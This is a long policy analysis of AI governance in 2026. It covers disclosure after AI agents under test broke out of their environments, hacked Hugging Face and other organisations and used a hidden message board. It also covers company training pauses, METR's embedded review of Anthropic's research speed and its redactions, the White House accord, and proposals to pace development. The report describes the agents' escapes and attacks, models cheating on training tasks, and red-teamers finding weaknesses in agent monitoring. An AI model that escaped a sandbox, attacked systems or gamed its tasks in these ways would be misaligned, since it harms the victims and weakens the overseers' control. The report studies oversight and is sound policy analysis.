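In the last three cases, the testers told the public within a week of noticing something wrong. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, most of the delay came before the testers noticed, while nobody was checking. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents runs from discovery, so it would not have led to earlier disclosure in any of the three cases, but better monitoring would have. An OpenAI team, however, knew about the message board for weeks, and the public heard about it only after agents had used a later version to attack another company.

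All of them told the public, though no AI law seems to have required it. California decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold in SB 53, and Anthropic's incidents, which did less damage, would probably have fallen below it too. New York's law had not taken effect. European rules on serious incidents may have applied to the models on sale there, but reports under those rules go to regulators. AISI, which is a government body and not a developer, said it was publishing so that others could learn from its mistakes.

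The victims also depended on the testers to tell them about the break-ins. Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July but could not reach one of them at first. The other two had not noticed the break-ins and might never have found out if Anthropic had kept quiet.

### Who slowed down

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume as security improved. On 25 July it stopped all work with the research model and models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

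OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and had not started it by 26 August. Its new, ongoing monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

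OpenAI slowed its work on Astra for a separate reason. On 7 August it decided it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model, and paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, although a different model from the same family was involved in the attack on OpenAI's own systems. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the government about the delay voluntarily. Much of the work on Astra was still paused on 18 August.

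OpenAI's safety framework required it to hold back at the "critical" level until safeguards were ready, so this was a conditional pause that a company carried out. Fortune (2026) described the August measures as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The pause was short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the decision, and Axios covered the launch in *AI creators race to understand their creations*. OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how long the pause delayed the release.

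In mid-August Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it kept to the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it revealed that it had paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. Most of that training had resumed by then. It had also suspended hacking tests of unreleased models, whether run by its own staff or by outsiders. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune on 2 September that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, which suggests that neither Google nor Meta had announced one.

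The two companies slowed down at roughly the same time, but apparently not in response to each other. Each announced its training pause when the pause was over or nearly over, so a rival that wanted to match it would have learned of it too late. Fudenberg and Koh describe this problem in their race models.

Other pressures affected how long the pauses lasted. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason both to keep releasing models and to avoid another accident. OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. He expected the length of such pauses to depend partly on the market.

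### Less time to test

Competition also seems to be reducing the time for testing. Chris Canal, the chief executive of EquiStamp, a company that tests models for others, told Axios that outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch, but by July 2026 sometimes got as little as five days as companies raced to ship. Other testers gave similar accounts in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, and said they often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. A tester with five days and a low cap can't run long or difficult tests.

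This evidence comes from people whose work depends on getting more access, and they gave no list of models and dates. It does fit the nine days that OpenAI's staff reportedly had to test GPT-4o in 2024. Anthropic has described similar pressure on its internal checks. By spring 2026 it was creating training exercises faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those in use, such as tasks that were broken or that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic suspects that faults it failed to remove contributed to the July incidents. It did not blame competition for the haste, but competition is the most likely reason.

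The July accidents happened during tests, so longer test windows before launch would not have prevented them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He wants outsiders to test models while companies are still training them. That would require companies to agree to deeper access than a few days before launch.

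Evaluators already depend on that agreement. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing windows and limited access. In its report on Hugging Face, METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with companies and knew the report might discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. This concern influenced its drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. METR's openness is reassuring, but readers still can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that concern.

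### Openness or exposure

The summer's events can support the view that voluntary openness works. OpenAI's statement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its records, which no law required, and Anthropic then reported break-ins that two of the victims had missed. OpenAI invited METR back twice to give it more data, and published details that Anthropic used to build its own simulations of the attack. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said the incident proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

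A more sceptical view is that companies disclosed what outsiders had seen or were about to see. When OpenAI found out, Hugging Face had already published its account and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so Hugging Face might well have identified the attacker by itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the day before OpenAI admitted its part, it had described another accident: a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. AISI's agents had also left traces on GitHub.

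Anthropic's report is the best evidence against the sceptics, since the incidents it disclosed had gone unnoticed, the longest for at least three months. But Anthropic searched for them only after OpenAI's admission, when anyone might have asked whether the same thing had happened at Anthropic. OpenAI's decision to announce the Astra slowdown is also evidence against the sceptics, because few outsiders could have detected the slowdown.

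The most informative case is an accident that no outsider can see. The nearest example is OpenAI's message board, which stayed private from May until August, though this may have been because the people who knew about it did not grasp its importance. The record suggests that visible harm prompted the first disclosure and that openness then led to more disclosure than the law required. It gives little reason to expect similar disclosure after an accident that stays inside one company.

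METR had already documented dozens of such incidents across the major developers in its spring assessment, The Decoder reported. After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to log incidents systematically and allow deeper investigations of the worst ones.

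## August to November 2026: outside evaluators inside the companies

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They read internal records, saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. They were close to being embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company's staff, systems and records, much like an employee's, but the project had an end date and they never used the unreleased models themselves. METR could still compare Anthropic's summary of its internal risks with some of the records behind it, while an official who reads such a summary has little to compare it with.

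### The terms of access

Anthropic took part voluntarily and could turn down individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It could afford to work unpaid because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR.

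Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it. The list includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power each stage used, benchmark scores for internal models and the company's own studies of how much AI speeds up its work. Anthropic also shared forecasts of how a future model would perform.

METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, which Anthropic could not change. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR could tell readers that information had been removed and whether a finding depended heavily on it.

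In September, METR (2026) ran a short pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days through a remote connection. It gave the model five tasks, including a restricted version of a popular contest in training a small language model quickly. METR wrote a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. A test like this can suggest how useful one model would be to researchers. But to learn whether models are improving faster than before, an evaluator needs scores and dates for a series of models, including those never released.

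Bank supervision is a much older way of putting outsiders inside companies. In the United States, government examiners work at the largest banks year-round. A bank can't choose its examiners or refuse to show them its records, and regulators can order it to change what it does.

| | Short test of Opus 5.5 | METR's project at Anthropic | Supervision of a large American bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | Anthropic | Anthropic | The law |
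| Who pays | METR works unpaid | METR works unpaid, with free use of models | Mostly banks, through compulsory fees |
| How long it lasts | Ten business days | Eleven weeks | As long as the bank operates |
| What outsiders examine | The model | Records and staff, but not the unreleased models themselves | Records, systems and staff |
| Who controls the public text | METR and Anthropic together | METR, apart from Anthropic's redactions | The regulator, which keeps most findings secret |
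| Power to force changes | None | None | Orders and fines |

Bank supervisors have more power than METR but tell the public less. Their reports on individual banks are confidential, and banks are not allowed to publish them. Supervisors also do not always use their power in time. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

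An AI evaluator that works with competing developers also has to keep each one's secrets from the others. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and attackers later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator becomes a more attractive target as it learns more of developers' secrets.

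### About twice the earlier pace

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. METR's evidence is much less informative about other kinds of work, such as deciding which research idea to pursue.

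Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The main statistical evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

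The result also depends on how much harder the index assumes some tasks are than others. Any combined score needs such an assumption. When METR varied it, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the benchmarks alone can't establish that the pace of progress has doubled. METR also relied on other evidence, much of it secret.

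When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case their past progress looks better than it was and 1.4 is too low. Brinsa mentions a related worry, that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so an ordinary recovery would look like acceleration.

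According to Mowshowitz, adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, given earlier in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects what METR expected to find.

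### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

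Employees gave conflicting accounts of the speed-up, according to Brinsa. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer can write an experiment in an afternoon and then wait days for it to run.

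Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gives AI too much credit. Researchers who have more ideas to test also need more computing power to test them. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour and the company doubles its research computing power to match. Progress then goes twice as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would go 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so the labour by itself explains only 46% of the increase. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at Anthropic below half.

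By the same formula, the polls look too optimistic. If every researcher did 12 times as much, progress would be 3.9 times as fast even without more computing power. Doubling the pace of progress would take only about 3.5 times as much labour. Staff may be overestimating how much AI helps them, or AI may be speeding up tasks that were not holding the research back.

Part of the dispute over AI's share is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power because AI had given them more experiments to run, METR could reasonably count some of the result as an effect of AI. But the distinction matters to a government that wants to slow the process, because if research computing power contributes as much as Tadepalli thinks, limiting it would slow the process more than one would expect from METR's 80% figure. Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power researchers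 use to test ideas, so it does not conflict with METR's finding about training compute.

For now, AI at Anthropic mainly helps people do research. Staff told METR they saw early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of model training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, the pace could rise above October's level, and the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know could matter more each month.

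### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them, according to Mowshowitz. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

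METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to keep secret. It recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

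McCandlish's argument has some merit. An analysis of what limits AI research would help any competitor trying to remove the same limits, and the race models give little reason to want a closer or faster race. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so the company has both safety and commercial reasons to make them. An outsider who sees only the redactions can't tell which reason led to a particular one.

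The secret evidence was also hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. A trustworthy witness could have summarised clear evidence without losing much, but other experts might have read these ambiguous records differently, and they never saw them. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that its hidden case is stronger than its public one. He may be right, but nobody outside can confirm it.

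METR's spring assessment of four developers had similar rules, and METR said the companies had no editorial control. That time, however, METR did not report losing most of its best evidence.

The subjects of the two projects probably explain much of the difference. In the spring METR asked whether AI agents might slip out of a company's control. In the autumn it asked what was making research faster, which a rival would want to know. A right to redact may therefore do great damage to a study of capability but little to a study of safeguards. The race also makes capability important to the public, so competition leads companies to hide the most about the subject outsiders have the most reason to examine.

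Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full report without publishing it and form a second opinion, besides METR's, that did not depend on the company's goodwill. But they might leak it, and a company that expected a subpoena might hesitate to invite evaluators in.

### Two versions of the August risk report

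METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could compare it with the public version, which Anthropic published on 14 August and which covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic also said it had become less confident in its assessment, because its models did so well on some tests that the tests no longer showed improvement.

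The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, it gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

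Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its central estimate, but a reader could just as easily have assumed a figure of 1.3 and had no way to know that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. The danger of helping rivals is a weak excuse for this vagueness, because the words "roughly two" would not teach a competitor any research method.

The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at that number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when its overall progress is, or is soon expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and it is plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than growth in computing power or other resources.

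The August report made a different comparison, between the speed of research with AI and its speed without AI. METR guessed that progress in October was twice as fast as in the past, and that without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the past pace. By that guess, AI was making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic could therefore truthfully deny that AI had doubled its speed and still meet the first part of its threshold.

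On 5 November, METR also published a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. In a filing in early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic had already met it. A company can face penalties under securities law for misleading investors in such a filing, so it has a strong reason not to play down the risk. No such law covers most of what it tells the public about its models.

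METR's correction appeared twelve weeks after the risk report and sixteen weeks after the date the report covered. By then, employees had been using a newer model, Model 4, for about six weeks. At twice the old pace of development, sixteen weeks bring as much progress as thirty-two weeks used to. An evaluator who reviews each report after publication will fall further behind as development speeds up, unless the company shares its drafts or lets the evaluator work inside the company permanently.

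Even so, the public version contained things that Anthropic could have kept quiet. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and revealed Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing so much that it did not have to, assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst.

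METR can test that assumption to some extent, and it has not always agreed with the company. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR criticised a staff survey in the report for its sample size and how it framed its questions, and thought the report's argument neglected the possibility of a substantial speed-up. By autumn, METR's own main finding was a substantial speed-up.

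### Have other companies followed?

Anthropic let METR review the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, as well as its research speed. METR published its review of that section on 20 October. OpenAI has given outsiders narrower access. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses and described the work on 22 October. A METR employee had tested part of Anthropic's monitoring in the same way in March.

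This kind of work gives rivals little to copy, but it can't show whether a company is close to automating its research. METR lists an assessment of that question at Anthropic, but none at OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

Anthropic's openness could therefore put it at a disadvantage. It drew headlines about the speed of its research, while companies that may be accelerating just as much drew none. Anthropic may gain if investors see the finding as evidence of a lead, but if legislators see it as a reason to restrict Anthropic, other companies will learn to keep evaluators out. Requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators would remove that disadvantage, but the government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement.

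### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The signatories, listed by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. The text takes up one page, and the signatures another. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

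1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should make sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
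4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved, including the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord's controls apply during training, so a company can't postpone them by delaying a release. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to following them either way.

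The accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei, who had called that month for the industry to slow down, described the accord as only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

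The third layer is the closest the government has come to asking for embedded evaluators. Mascellino's account includes no minimum stay, right to particular records or rule on redactions. A company could host METR for eleven weeks or pay a consultant to read its policies for two days, and in either case say it had an outside evaluator. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed might not count, because the auditor's job is to judge whether controls work. The three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's monitoring are closer to that job. The auditor also reports to the company's board, so a company could apparently follow all four layers without telling the public anything.

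A board can act only on the information that reaches it, which was already the problem with Microsoft's test in India. Basu notes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the company gave an outside auditor access to the staff raising such warnings, the auditor could hear them directly and take them to the board committee.

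In August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the text by 10 September, CBS News reported. Until the text is public, outsiders can't know which tests companies are supposed to run or whether a company has followed the framework.

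## June to December 2026: proposals to slow or pause development

The White House accord of September 2026 committed six AI companies to closer checks on their models, but none of its four layers limited how fast the companies could improve them. People at Anthropic and OpenAI had been discussing such limits since June. Most of them wanted pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Over six months, the proposals moved from restricting what a company may release to restricting what it may train and how its own staff may use the resulting models.

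### An option, a petition and a plan

In June, Anthropic published a report on AI that builds AI and called for an option to slow down. AI workers later petitioned for tools to pace development. Neither request bound any company, but both concerned preparations for a slowdown. To slow down together, companies would need an agreed way to measure their speed and someone to check it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), outside testers would check every frontier model above a set amount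 of training compute for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block an unsafe release, but under the proposal as summarized there, the company could still have used the model internally.

By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had leaders who wanted to slow development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported on 8 September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped for a slowdown. OpenAI also reported that its agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

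Amodei gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack had been its own.

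Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 have real faults to study, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check its promises, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow development. Evaluators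 can't report that a company is going too fast until someone defines "too fast", and Amodei gave no figure until November.

Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella backed the plan within hours, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented and Washington then called it a hoax. In October someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise it after safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

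### OpenAI's measure

On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a way to measure progress. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly they predict, so a lower score is better. To calculate it, engineers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, drop the minus sign, and average the results. A model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% would score (0.22 + 1.61) / 2, or about 0.92.

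The left-hand figures below are OpenAI's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these figures convert to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
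| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small, but the next token is often obvious, so a model can improve its average only by getting better at the hard cases.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that a company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Suppose the limit were a loss of 0.70 and the milestone were a monitoring system that caught 99% of planted sabotage. A company whose system caught only 90% would have to stop pretraining at 0.70 and work on monitoring. Engineers can measure loss during training, so this limit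 could apply before staff had used the model.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Altman wanted the whole field to agree on common limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued against building AGI in secret, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Both reactions appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

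### Five principles and a 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law for companies at or near the frontier. It rests on five principles, which Parekh summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers test models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
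3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

These rules would cover most of what existing disclosure laws leave out. A company could no longer put off its duties by delaying a release, and officials would have power over models used only by the company's staff.

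Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although staff can use it for safety and security work. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported the new rule the same day. Amodei called such steps experiments, which means Anthropic could drop them.

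How much a wait for a new model slows research depends on how good the model is, because researchers can keep working with the old one. A two-week wait would set them back a little over one day if the new model would make them 10% faster, and a week if it would double their speed.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's offer of 14-day waits hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that nobody could stop. Six waits would delay that AI by 84 days if all progress stopped during them, an assumption he describes as optimistic. If research continued during the waits and each new model sped it up by 10%, the delay would be about eight days.

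The waiting period also gives employees more time to find a model's faults. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed the model's worst behaviour. Under the new rule, employees can spend two weeks using a model for other tasks before it works on its successor. That is much better than a day, though still short for finding very rare faults.

The longer legal wait would slow research more. Anthropic trained three models between July and October 2026, about one every 40 days. At that rate, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers two or three models behind the newest. But the rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might try to split one large advance into several small ones. To prevent this, an agency would have to compare each model with the last one researchers were allowed to use, not just the one before it.

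Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following.

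Anthropic took another voluntary step, with a less certain benefit, when it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) treated the pause as the main news in the essay. Anthropic's researchers can still use a new model to build the next one after 14 days, while the public waits until the filters are ready. The pause protects people from malicious customers, but it could widen the gap between the models used inside the company and those available to the public, which opponents of delayed releases fear.

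Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. He wanted to prevent AI from recursively improving itself without human oversight, and considered loss too narrow a measure for that purpose. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic would combine measures of what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI.

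| Proposal | What it would limit | Trigger | Who checks | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Release | A failed safety test | Outside testers and government | Nobody yet |
| Amodei, September | Speed of progress | Limits that companies still have to agree | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, but only to admit evaluators |
| Pachocki, November | Further pretraining | A loss limit, if monitoring is not good enough | Each company applies the limit to itself | Nobody yet |
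| Amodei, November | Training, use in research, and release | A failed test, a much better model, or a capability threshold without matching safety | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Nobody by law; Anthropic through its own experiments |
| Kaplan, December | Self-improvement without human oversight | A combination of three measures | Independent evaluators inside companies | Nobody yet |

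### Why computing power is a poor gauge

Most AI laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, because it is easy to define and a company knows it in advance. This works as long as a more capable model needs a bigger training run. Caputo (2025) warned early on in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this assumption was failing, because companies had begun to improve models by letting them reason for longer before answering.

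Better algorithms are a larger problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train one year, an equally capable model would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would cover the first model but miss the other two.

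Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below that threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that algorithms had produced much of the recent improvement and that AI was doing more of the work of finding them. Progress could therefore speed up even if training runs stayed the same size.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thinks this threshold would affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The tenfold cut would help for a while, but if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the new threshold would be as outdated after about 15 months as the old one is now.

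McCandlish also blames the old compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside the rules, but the threshold is only part of the reason. The attack also did too little harm to count as a reportable incident in California, and a lower threshold would not change that.

### What to measure instead

Loss reflects better algorithms because it measures a result of training, but it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but Radar Digital lists their AECI scores as 130, 133 and 140. At Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year, that 10-point gain equals about eight months of progress, which a limit on loss would not have captured. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the AECI, compared with 149 for o3. The companies use different test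 texts and the AECI runs had different settings, so small differences between the two companies mean little.

Loss could mislead regulators about the pace of AI progress, as the history of OpenAI's own models shows. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although models learned to reason and became far more useful. It then began to fall quickly. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR that OpenAI's loss has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Measured capabilities did not speed up nearly as much.

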